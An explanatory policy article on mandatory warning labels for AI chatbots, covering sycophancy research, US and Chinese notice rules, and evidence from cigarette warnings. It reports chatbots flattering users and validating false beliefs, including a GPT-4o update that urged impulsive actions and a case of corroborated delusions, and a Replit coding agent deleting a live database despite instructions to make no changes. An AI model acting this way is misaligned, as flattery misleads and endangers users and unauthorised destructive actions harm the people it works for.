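# Mandatory warning labels on AI chatbots: mental-health and technical safety notices, and the case for and against them

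## What a warning label on a chatbot would be, and the argument for one

A warning label on an AI chatbot is a notice in or beside the chat window that names a hazard of using the chatbot. The label is mandatory when the law requires the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, to display it. Similar warnings include the health warning on a cigarette packet and the boxed warning that the US Food and Drug Administration requires on some medicines.

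Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such a label in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Participants told a chatbot about a real conflict with someone in their lives, and a banner stayed above the conversation throughout. One version of the banner said that the chatbot was AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." For example, someone who had left a friend out of a party would have seen that warning above any reply telling her that her decision was reasonable.

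Some public demands for labels go further than this banner. In December 2025, attorneys general, the chief law officers of US states and territories, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and ten other addressees to ask for "clear and conspicuous warnings" about "potentially harmful outputs", visible at all times on the screen where the user types (US attorneys general, 2025). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) puts the number who joined at 42. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *AI needs a warning label before it's too late*, called for legally required warnings on every AI product. By contrast, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, lists relying on warning labels among the things policymakers should not do.

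State legislatures have mostly chosen a milder notice that names no hazard. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, and all twelve require the operator to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

### Chatbots, companions and agents

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a user types or says. Current chatbots run on a large language model, software that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) distinguishes general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from companion chatbots, which their makers design and market for emotional support or company. Replika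 and Character.AI are well-known companion chatbots.

Companion chatbots are advertised differently from general-purpose ones, but the distinction is much less clear in how people use them. JCOTS cites a British survey in which teenagers' favourite "companion" was ChatGPT, and a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. A duty that covered only companion products would miss most of the people who use a chatbot as a companion. Most of the twelve state laws cover only human-like bots that sustain a relationship over time, but Tobey and colleagues count five, including Colorado's, that cover any bot simulating human conversation.

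An agent is an AI system that writes text and also takes actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending email. A command is a line of text that a computer carries out directly, and a single wrong command can erase a folder.

### Why chatbots agree with people

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. Researchers have measured different behaviours under that name. A second paper led by Ibrahim, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), lists agreeing with factual errors, endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel, supporting political views the user already holds, and failing to question how the user frames a situation. The attorneys general instead defined sycophancy by motive, describing a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". A behavioural definition suits a label better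 because anyone can check whether a model agreed with a false statement without having to interpret what it "pursues".

The usual explanation for chatbots' tendency to agree with users is that they are trained on human approval. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of ordinary text (pre-training), then to imitate good answers to sample questions (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their picks, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers even slightly favor those that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement more highly, and the chatbot is trained to agree more.

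Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a question in which the user has signalled a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model endorses the belief before RLHF. When training pushes only gently, their result reduces to:

change in rate of agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

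Here β measures how hard training pushes toward reward. The bracket on the right determines the direction of change, and sycophancy grows if agreeing answers earn more reward than correcting ones. The middle term measures how readily the model's behavior can shift. It equals 0.25 for a model that endorses the false belief half the time and about 0.02 for one that endorses it 2% of the time, so the same biased raters increase sycophancy about a thirteenth as much in the second model.

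In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and the model began validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Users in the trial had liked the updated model, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

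Approval may not be the main cause, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three openly documented model families at each stage of training. In all nine comparisons, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

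Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Models fresh from pre-training already tend to agree with a claim that appears in the question, and more so if the claim comes from a professor. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects comes mostly from later training. The two papers disagree on this last point, since the pre-trained models that Yang and colleagues tested gave up correct answers under objection 59% to 78% of the time. However, the papers used different objections. Yang and colleagues escalated to arguments and citations, while the plainest objection in the other study amounted to "Are you sure?" Both teams also worked with small models, of around eight billion parameters or fewer, so neither result establishes what happened inside ChatGPT. Still, the attorneys general,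 who singled out RLHF in their letter, probably identified only part of the mechanism.

### The kinds of notice

Proposals for "warnings" cover six different things.

| Notice | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Tells the user only that they are talking to an AI and not a person | "This chatbot is AI, not human", another banner used by Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Accuracy notice | Tells the user that outputs may be wrong | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." |
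| Hazard warning | Names a specific harm, such as dependence or being agreed with when wrong | The banner about agreement and validation |
| Timed reminder | Appears again after a fixed period of use | A pop-up every three hours suggesting a break |
| Triggered notice | Appears only when the system detects a risky situation | A message after the user mentions suicide |
| Permission prompt | Asks the user to approve an agent's action before the agent takes it | "Run this command?", with buttons to allow or refuse |

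AI disclosures, accuracy notices and hazard warnings are defined by their content, while timed reminders and triggered notices are defined by when they appear and can have any content. One pop-up can therefore be both an AI disclosure and a timed reminder, as in California's rule for minors. Evidence for or against a label has to come from tests of labels with the same kind of content and timing. A failed test of an AI disclosure is not evidence against a hazard warning, and a banner that works the first time someone sees it may not work the fortieth time.

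A permission prompt differs from the other labels because the agent waits until the user answers it, whereas a user can keep chatting without reading a banner. The user can still click "allow" without reading the prompt, though, and "Run this command?" doesn't identify a hazard unless the prompt also shows what the command would delete.

Some notices are hard to classify under this scheme, especially ChatGPT's footer. It stays on the input screen and concerns unintended outputs, so OpenAI could argue that it already meets the attorneys general's demand. It is still an accuracy notice. It advises users to check the chatbot's answers, which helps with a date or a dosage, but a user has nothing to look up when the chatbot tells her that her friends don't deserve her. The banner about agreement also describes the chatbot's outputs, but it counts as a hazard warning because it tells users that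 the chatbot errs toward agreeing with them, and so which replies to distrust.

A crisis-line referral is a triggered notice but not a hazard warning, because it directs users to help without mentioning any part the chatbot may have played in the danger. Existing California law requires companion chatbot operators to keep a protocol that includes referring users to a suicide hotline or crisis text line, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. A California bill, AB 1988, would make operators issue warnings and then interrupt the conversation after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The interruption would not be a notice, because it would change what the product does.

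A clause in the terms of service can describe a hazard plainly and still not be a label, because of where it appears. The user accepts it once, at sign-up, perhaps months before the conversation in which it would matter. It mostly helps the company, which can later argue that the user agreed to the risk.

### Three hazards

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for support in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other relationships or harms daily life. A systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, finds that the evidence on AI companions does not establish this pattern as a clinical disorder. In the best-known case, a Florida teenager died by suicide after an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company, alleging that sexual and emotional abuse by the chatbot led to his death, as the psychiatrist Allen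 Frances and a co-author recount in Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025).

The second hazard is reinforcement of false beliefs, where a chatbot agrees with something untrue that the user already suspects or believes and so strengthens it. The attorneys general wrote of "delusional outputs", but they defined the term to include any output that is false or likely to mislead, so even a wrong train time would count. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) gives a narrower example, a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of escalating disturbance. His exchanges with a chatbot appeared to corroborate his delusions and contradict medical advice. The psychiatrists attribute the episode to a substance, so the chatbot reinforced the delusions but did not start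 them.

Users who run commands written by an AI face a more mechanical hazard, because a command can do something they did not intend and may be unable to undo. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and apologised. A banner warning about flattery or attachment would not have helped Lemkin, because neither played a part in the deletion.

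### The argument for a mandate

Advocates usually argue by analogy. The Washington Examiner piece compares chatbots with cigarettes, opioids and antidepressants, and argues that chatbots should also carry a warning in bold letters. The comparison with drugs supports more than a label, however. A medicine with a boxed warning has already gone through clinical trials and expert review, so a label alone would copy only the last and easiest step. Frances and his co-author wanted the whole process for chatbots when they wrote in Psychiatric Times.

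Without the analogies, the case for a mandate rests on six premises.

1. The product carries a hazard that users underestimate. Both halves matter, since a warning gives nothing to people who already know. JCOTS cites a survey in which around half of American teenagers said they distrust information from chatbots. Those teenagers may have little need of an accuracy notice, but it does not follow that they expect to become attached.
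2. Users will notice the notice and understand it.
3. Those who do will act more safely. They will stop sooner, ask a friend, or read the command before running it. Thinking less of the chatbot is not enough.
4. The notice does little harm and displaces nothing better. A warning could put off someone who has no other confidant. It could also give an operator a reason to leave the model as it is, when JCOTS, for one, suggests requiring a default model with limited sycophancy.
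5. A government may compel the notice and can enforce it. US constitutional law restricts compelled speech, meaning speech that the government orders someone to make. The attorneys general maintain that state law already obliges companies to warn users of applicable risks. But a lawsuit on that ground typically follows an injury, whereas a mandate can fix the wording beforehand.
6. Companies and users can bear the cost. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed one chatbot bill in that state, SB 1119, as overly prescriptive and burdensome unless amended.

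The rates in the second and third premises multiply. If four in ten users read a banner and one in ten of those readers then acts differently, the banner changes the behavior of one user in twenty-five. That could still be worthwhile if the harm is grave and the banner imposes almost no burden, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth and sixth premises. ITIF disputes the description of the hazard, an earlier step in the argument, as well as the remedy. In its list, it also urges policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy" or perpetuate an "addiction" narrative.

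Two versions of the argument try to avoid relying on the third premise. One holds that people have a right to know what a product may do to them, whatever they then decide. On that view, a warning that people understand but ignore has still served its purpose, though it must at least be true and legible. The other holds that warnings change how companies behave. The Washington Examiner piece asserts that this happens when firms have to print warnings where users can see them, but offers no evidence. The piece's own precedent, cigarette labels, complicates its case. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that the federal law on those labels barred some smokers' claims that manufacturers had failed to warn them, so the mandatory warning gave the companies legal protection.

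## The notices that have been proposed and enacted

Most of the chatbot notices that American lawmakers have enacted state only that the chatbot is not a person. The demand closest to a hazard warning appears in a non-binding letter. Gluck and Fryc (2026) count 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in their *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* for the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology and privacy think tank. The texts differ most in what a notice must state, but also in who must see it and how often it appears.

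### The attorneys general's letter

The attorneys general sent their letter on 9 December 2025 to thirteen companies, including the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and of companion apps such as Replika and Nomi. They listed sixteen safeguards and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. The attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group. California's attorney general is not on the list of signatories that the Pennsylvania Attorney General published, although eleven of the thirteen addresses on the letter are in California.

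The fourth safeguard is a permanent warning on the screen where the user types. The attorneys general wanted it to address "unintended and potentially harmful outputs" but left the wording to the companies. That phrase could cover a wrong dosage, a recipe for poison or a flattering reply, and a company could comply with one sentence that mentions none of these. The demand applies to generative AI software in general, including image generators, and to users of all ages.

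Safeguard number ten would require companies to "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who had received potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. The statutes and bills described below contain no such requirement. The notice would be closer to a carmaker's letter about faulty brakes than to a label, because the company would have to find the output in its records, judge that it could do harm, and then contact the person. If a chatbot had assured a man for a week that his neighbours were spying on him, a permanent banner could only warn him about the mistakes chatbots make in general, whereas the company could tell him, outside the conversation that misled him, that those particular replies were unreliable.

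The demand is problematic because the letter defines "delusional output" so broadly. Besides anything false or likely to mislead, the definition "includes anthropomorphic outputs", meaning replies in which the chatbot presents itself as something like a living person. A companion chatbot that tells its user it missed her meets this definition, so Replika might have to notify its customers after most conversations. Only the words "potentially harmful" narrow the duty, and the attorneys general did not define them. They may have had serious cases in mind, since they also suggest responding within 24 hours to "high-risk outputs". But a company that took the definition literally would send so many notices that users would stop opening them.

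The letter creates no new legal duty. A company that ignored it would risk a lawsuit under the existing state laws the attorneys general invoke, which also cover defective products and unfair practices. A court would then have to decide whether those laws require a warning.

### New York's accuracy notice

On 9 March 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill requiring an AI accuracy notice (A3411B in the Assembly, S934 in the Senate), and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November. The bill followed a 2024 incident in which Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers. Two of those lawmakers, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, introduced the bill, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

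New York lawmakers softened their generative AI warning bill before passing it. The first version, the State Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025), called for a "warning" that outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", displayed so as to "consistently apprise the user". The final version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), calls for a "notice" that outputs "may be inaccurate". Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $25,000 to $1,000 per violation, according to *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

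Dropping "inappropriate" removed the only word that could have covered sycophancy. A reply that feeds a delusion or urges a rash decision is arguably inappropriate, though the word is so vague that few users would have read it that way. "Inaccurate" fits such replies poorly, because they are often judgments that a user can't look up. Dropping "consistently" matters less, because the final text still requires a clear and conspicuous notice on the system's user interface. Even so, a company might have argued that showing the notice once at the start was enough.

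The bill bound the owner, licensee or operator of any generative AI system, and Troutman Pepper Locke read it as covering tools that a company uses only internally as well as products for the public. It did not define "clearly and conspicuously". New York lawmakers had been more exact a year earlier, when they required sellers who set prices from personal data to disclose that they do so. That law specifies the sentence the customer must see and requires it to appear at or near the price.

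Hochul called the bill "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". She objected that it would have applied to artistic or expressive content not meant to be factual, which she thought might breach free-speech protections. The objection has some merit on practical grounds, because the final definition covered images, video and audio. A notice that outputs may be inaccurate makes sense under an answer about income tax but very little sense beside a picture of a dragon. A bill limited to chatbots that answer questions would have avoided most of this problem. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association lobbied the governor on the bill, and trade groups representing firms such as OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it.

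The veto probably changed little for people who use ChatGPT, which already displays such a notice. Campbell contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, whose warning is in the terms of service rather than on the screen where users write their prompts. Vanel hopes to agree on a compromise with the governor in 2027.

### New York's and California's companion chatbot laws

New York's notice requirement for companion chatbots took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell users, in speech or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the beginning of an interaction, where it is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The requirement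 covers users of all ages.

The notice is meant to limit emotional attachment, though its text doesn't mention attachment. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), Assemblymember Alex Bores argued that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human and have feelings about it, and that the reminder interrupts this process. If he is right, the notice gives users no new information, so any benefit would have to come from the interruption or from reminding users of something they know but have stopped thinking about.

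The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), an earlier bill for the same part of New York law, prescribed the exact wording of the notice and required it to be either spoken or shown in bold capitals of at least sixteen-point type. The notice described the companion as a computer program and added that it was "unable to feel human emotion". That phrase addresses the belief that the companion cares about the user, which could sustain an attachment even in someone who knows it is software. The enacted law leaves the phrase out and lets the operator choose the wording.

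Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, a companion chatbot law, on 13 October 2025. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, but must always tell users it knows to be minors. At least every three hours of a continuing interaction, it must also remind those minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law requires this reminder "by default", which seems to leave room for a setting that turns it off. If a user of any age expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service.

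The law also requires a notice that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". Every user must be able to see it on the app, the website or wherever else they reach the service. Of the notices in California's law, this one is closest to a hazard warning, because it at least implies that the product could be bad for someone. However, it doesn't specify the harm or which minors should avoid the product.

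The combined effect is uneven. An adult who uses an app plainly advertised as an AI companion may see only the notice about minors, however long she uses it, unless she mentions suicide. A fifteen-year-old who has given a false date of birth may see no more, since the reminders depend on what the operator knows about the user's age. New York's law covers both users better in this respect because it has no age test.

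From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. SB 243 does not require them to report how many break reminders they showed or what users did after reading one.

### The other state companion laws

Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws in September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by then. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027, so most of the country's mandatory AI disclosures on companion chatbots have yet to appear.

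Gluck and Fryc code all twelve laws as requiring a timed reminder as well as the AI disclosure. Seven states require chatbots to repeat the disclosure to every user every three hours: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. California, Hawaii, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require the timed reminder only for minors. Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii and Washington set the interval for minors at one hour. Oregon's reminder is about taking a break, and California's is partly about that. An Oklahoma bill would have required reminders for minors every thirty minutes, but it had stalled by the tracker's summer count.

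Besides the AI disclosure, all twelve laws require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Some states extend this requirement to other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence toward others. Oregon, Colorado and Georgia also require a plan for users who keep showing signs of crisis.

None of these notices warns users that a chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong. Among the enacted laws in the tracker, Gluck and Fryc mark only Washington's as addressing sycophancy, and they do not list it among the regular disclosures. Several states restrict design features that encourage dependence, at least for minors, but the minors these laws protect may never see an explanation of the risk. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reports that New York joined these states on 28 October 2026 with a law on companion features for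 users under 18.

### California's mental-health label

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 56* (2025), or AB 56, requires a hazard warning and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its text does not support applying it to an ordinary chatbot. Some reporters nevertheless described it as a law about AI. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, for example, reported that it requires "AI and social media companies" to show minors mental-health labels.

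AB 56 applies to a "covered platform", a term defined in an earlier law on addictive feeds. Under Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*, a platform is covered only if it offers an addictive feed as a significant part of its service. Such a feed selects or ranks several pieces of media "generated or shared by users" based on information about the person watching. A stand-alone chatbot writes its own replies instead of ranking other people's posts. Those replies are hard to describe as user-generated, because the definition of "user" excludes the company that operates the service.

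An app that showed each person a personalised feed of characters or conversations made by other users could be a covered platform under AB 56, if the feed were a significant part of the service. Young users would also see the label before reaching a chatbot inside a social network, because the network must display it when they arrive. Even then, the label would refer only to social media. *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation* (2025), from the office of the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, likewise describes AB 56 as a duty on social media platforms, and expresses regret at the loss of AB 1064, a separate bill on chatbots.

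A legislature that wanted a hazard warning on chatbots could copy AB 56, which sets fixed wording for a warning on social media. The text attributes the warning to the US Surgeon General and states that social media may benefit some young users, but is linked to serious psychological harm and has not been shown to be safe for them. It must be printed in black on white.

The label must appear when the user first opens the platform each day, fill at least a quarter of the screen and stay for ten seconds unless the user closes it. After three hours of use in a day, and at least once an hour after that, it must reappear over at least three quarters of the screen for thirty seconds, and the user cannot close it. A teenager who spent five hours on a platform in one day would see the small label once and the large one three times, for a total of up to a hundred seconds.

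AB 56 is stricter than SB 243's chatbot reminder rule in two ways. It counts total use over the day, whereas SB 243 requires reminders for "continuing" interactions. If a girl chats for an hour before school, an hour after school and two hours at night, she has used the service for four hours, but an operator could argue that no single interaction lasted three hours. AB 56 also requires a social media platform to show the label unless it has reasonably determined that the user is over 17, while SB 243 requires a chatbot operator to remind only users it knows are minors.

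Cigarette labels gave manufacturers a defence against some smokers' claims, and the California Legislature also guarded against a similar effect. Under AB 56, a company cannot defend itself against a failure-to-warn claim on the grounds that it displayed the label or that a user closed it. SB 243 more generally preserves an operator's duties under other laws.

The reasons the legislature gave for AB 56 do not transfer easily to chatbots. It cited a study in which young people who used social media for at least three hours a day had double the risk of poor mental health outcomes. That offers some rationale for a three-hour label on social media, though the association doesn't establish that harm begins in the third hour. SB 243 uses the same interval for chatbots but states no findings.

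### Federal bills and China's draft rules

Congress has been working on a milder notice than California's label. On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, a package of online-safety bills for children, by 267 votes to 117, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The package includes the SAFE BOTs Act (House-passed text in the Congressional Record, on GovInfo), which would require chatbot providers to tell minors that they are talking to an AI system, both at the first interaction and whenever they ask. If a minor raises suicide, the provider would have to give details of a crisis hotline. The provider would also need policies to ensure that the chatbot advises a break after three hours of "continuous and uninterrupted" use.

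The bill's three-hour rule would not cover a girl who chats for four separate hours, but its age test is broader than California's. The duties apply where the provider knew or "should have known" that the user was a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* explains that a court would probably take this to include what a reasonably diligent company would have found out, so a provider could not avoid the duties simply by not asking users' ages.

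Gluck and Fryc's tracker lists the KIDS Act as requiring an AI disclosure to all users every three hours, but the passed text covers only minors and requires a break reminder, not an AI disclosure, at the three-hour mark. The tracker's entries for state laws may be similarly imprecise, so a company would have to read each statute before relying on them.

The AI Warnings And Resources for Education Act, one part of the package, appears in a draft of 22 June from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). It would have the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, prepare teaching material about chatbots for parents, educators and minors. Despite the word "Warnings" in its title, it would not require a notice on any chatbot.

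On the day the House passed the package, *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026), on the website of Representative Ted Lieu's office, called its prospects of clearing both chambers dim. In August a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, some of them about chatbots, and several senators dismissed the House package as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The tracker lists two Senate chatbot bills that have passed committee. Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act includes an AI disclosure for everyone, and Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act includes one for minors.

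The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is best known for proposing to ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it would also require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human at the start of each conversation and every thirty minutes after that. New York's rule requires the same basic message every three hours.

China's regulators have tied a notice more directly to dependence. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and for a pop-up when the provider detected signs of excessive dependence or addiction. American timed reminders appear regardless of the user's state of mind, whereas this pop-up would appear to the people most likely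 to need it, provided that the detection worked. The pop-up would tell users that the content came from an AI, but the draft did not require the provider to tell them why the pop-up had appeared.

### Which kinds of notice and which hazards the texts cover

The table sorts the main American texts by the kind of notice they require. Some appear more than once because they contain several notices.

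| Kind of notice | Text | What appears, and when | Who sees it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure, timed | New York companion law | "Not human" notice at the start, then every three hours | All users of AI companions | In force since November 2025 |
| AI disclosure | California SB 243 | Notice that the chatbot is artificial | Minors; others only if they could mistake it for a human | In force |
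| AI disclosure and break advice, timed | California SB 243 | Reminder every three hours | Known minors | In force |
| AI disclosure, mostly timed | Ten other state companion laws | "Not human" notice, with reminders every one to three hours | All users, or reminders for minors only | Hawaii's in force; nine start in 2027 |
| AI disclosure, with break advice | SAFE BOTs Act, in the KIDS Act | Disclosure at first use and when asked; break advice after three unbroken hours | Minors | Passed the House in June 2026 |
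| Accuracy notice | New York A3411B | Notice that outputs may be inaccurate | All users of generative AI | Vetoed in November 2026 |
| Suitability notice | California SB 243 | Notice that companions may not suit some minors | All users of companion chatbots | In force |
| Hazard warning, timed | California AB 56 | Label on mental-health harms, daily, after three hours and then hourly | Social media users not shown to be adults | Starts January 2027 |
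| Accuracy notice or hazard warning | Attorneys general, fourth safeguard | Permanent warning about harmful outputs, in the company's words | All users | Request without legal force |
| Triggered notice | Attorneys general, tenth safeguard | Message after a harmful output | Users who received it | Request without legal force |
| Triggered notice | All twelve state companion laws | Crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Users in crisis | Three in force; nine start in 2027 |

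The companion laws respond to emotional dependence, but the notices they require don't mention it. New York's reminder appears every three hours, yet it doesn't warn users that some people come to rely on a companion in ways that displace their relationships with other people. None of these chatbot laws yet requires the label some advocates want, which would be comparable to the one on cigarettes. The closest match in the table is California's label, which applies to a different product.

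The notices address the reinforcement of false beliefs even less. New York's vetoed notice would have helped with checkable errors, such as the invented allegations that prompted it, but much less with a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user's suspicion. The attorneys general wrote about sycophancy at length, but their fourth safeguard would let a company warn about harmful outputs without mentioning it, and their tenth depends on whether the company can recognise a harmful reply after sending it.

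None of these texts requires a permission prompt or a notice about running AI-written commands. California's SB 243 excludes bots that serve only for technical assistance, an exclusion that would cover many coding tools. New York's first draft listed "code" among the outputs of generative AI. Lawmakers later removed the word, but the final definition still included text and "other digital content", so a coding agent would probably have needed the accuracy notice. But a command can be free of errors and still erase the wrong database. Had the bill been in force when Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data, Replit could have complied by displaying a notice that its outputs may be inaccurate, without telling Lemkin that the agent could delete data.

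## What it takes for a warning to change behaviour

An operator complies with a notice law by displaying the notice, even if no user does anything differently. Whether the notice is effective depends on which effect counts. A banner warning that people can become dependent on a companion chatbot, for example, raises awareness if a user can later recall the hazard, and changes her belief if she accepts that the hazard is real. It changes her intention if she decides to chat less, and her conduct if she then does so. It reduces harm only if this change in conduct leaves her better off, which it does not if she just switches to another companion app.

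A warning can change what people think without changing what they do. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months they bought their cigarettes in ordinary American packs, in blank packs, or in packs with photographs of harms such as a gangrenous foot. Thoughts of quitting increased most with the photographs. On a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (always), the rise peaked at 0.60, compared with 0.34 for ordinary packs. Yet smokers with the photographs and smokers with ordinary packs both ended up smoking about two fewer cigarettes a day, and saliva tests for a by-product of nicotine found no difference between them.

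### The steps between seeing a warning and acting on it

Researchers usually break down how a warning changes behaviour into steps, using the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) used it to organise the research on workplace warnings. In the model, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who must get through a series of stages before acting, roughly five for a chatbot notice.

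The user must first notice the warning and look at it long enough to take it in. Someone busy reading a reply is unlikely to do so if the warning is a line of small print that never changes. The user must then understand it. The banner about agreement and validation is plain enough, but the attorneys general's phrase "potentially harmful outputs" is vague.

Next, the user must believe the warning. Past experience and the characteristics of the source affect people's attitudes and motivation (Wogalter, 2002). Two hundred pleasant conversations with a chatbot feel like good evidence against the warning. California's social media label at least cites the Surgeon General, while a chatbot company that writes its own notice is the source of a warning about its own product.

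Even a user who believes the warning may think it applies only to other people. If she thinks it applies to her, she also has to be able to act on it, and she can't follow advice to talk to a friend instead if she has no friends.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the losses add up. Suppose that 60% of users notice a banner, 70% of those understand it, 30% of those believe it and think it applies to them, and 20% of those act on it:

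0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0252

Out of 1,000 users, 600 notice the banner, 420 understand it, 126 think it applies to them and 25 act on it. About 2.5% change their behaviour, although most users notice the banner and most of those understand it.

| Step | Rate | Users who act if the rate rises by 10 points | Users who act if the rate reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
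| Understand | 70% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Think it applies to them | 30% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Act | 20% | 3.8% | 12.6% |

Because the rates multiply, a designer gains most from raising the lowest one. A banner that nobody could miss would still change the behaviour of only 4.2% of users. The size of California's social media label mainly helps with the first step, noticing the warning. A button beside the warning that sets a daily time limit might do more, because it would make acting easier.

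The calculation leaves out how hard each step is to improve. Enlarging a banner is easy, while persuading people that a warning concerns them may be very hard, so the step with the most to gain isn't always the best one to work on. The rates also affect one another. A bigger banner reaches people who would have ignored a smaller one, and they may be the least inclined to act on the warning.

### Cigarettes

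*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 participants. Warnings with pictures did better than text alone on 12 of 17 outcomes, including attention, emotional reaction and intention to quit. Few of the experiments measured smoking itself, so they provide little evidence of whether the warnings change it.

Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, measured whether warnings changed what smokers did. They labelled the packs of 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina for four weeks. Half the smokers, chosen at random, got one of the existing text warnings on the side of the pack. The other half got a picture and text across the top half of the front and back. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit for at least a day, against 34% in the text group. By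 the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group reported not having smoked for a week, a difference of about one smoker in fifty.

This doesn't really contradict the San Diego trial. Strong and colleagues had so few participants that their estimate was compatible with anything from a third to nearly four times the odds of quitting, and they had deliberately recruited people who were not ready to quit. Together, the two trials suggest that pictures have a small effect on behaviour, probably concentrated among smokers already inclined to stop.

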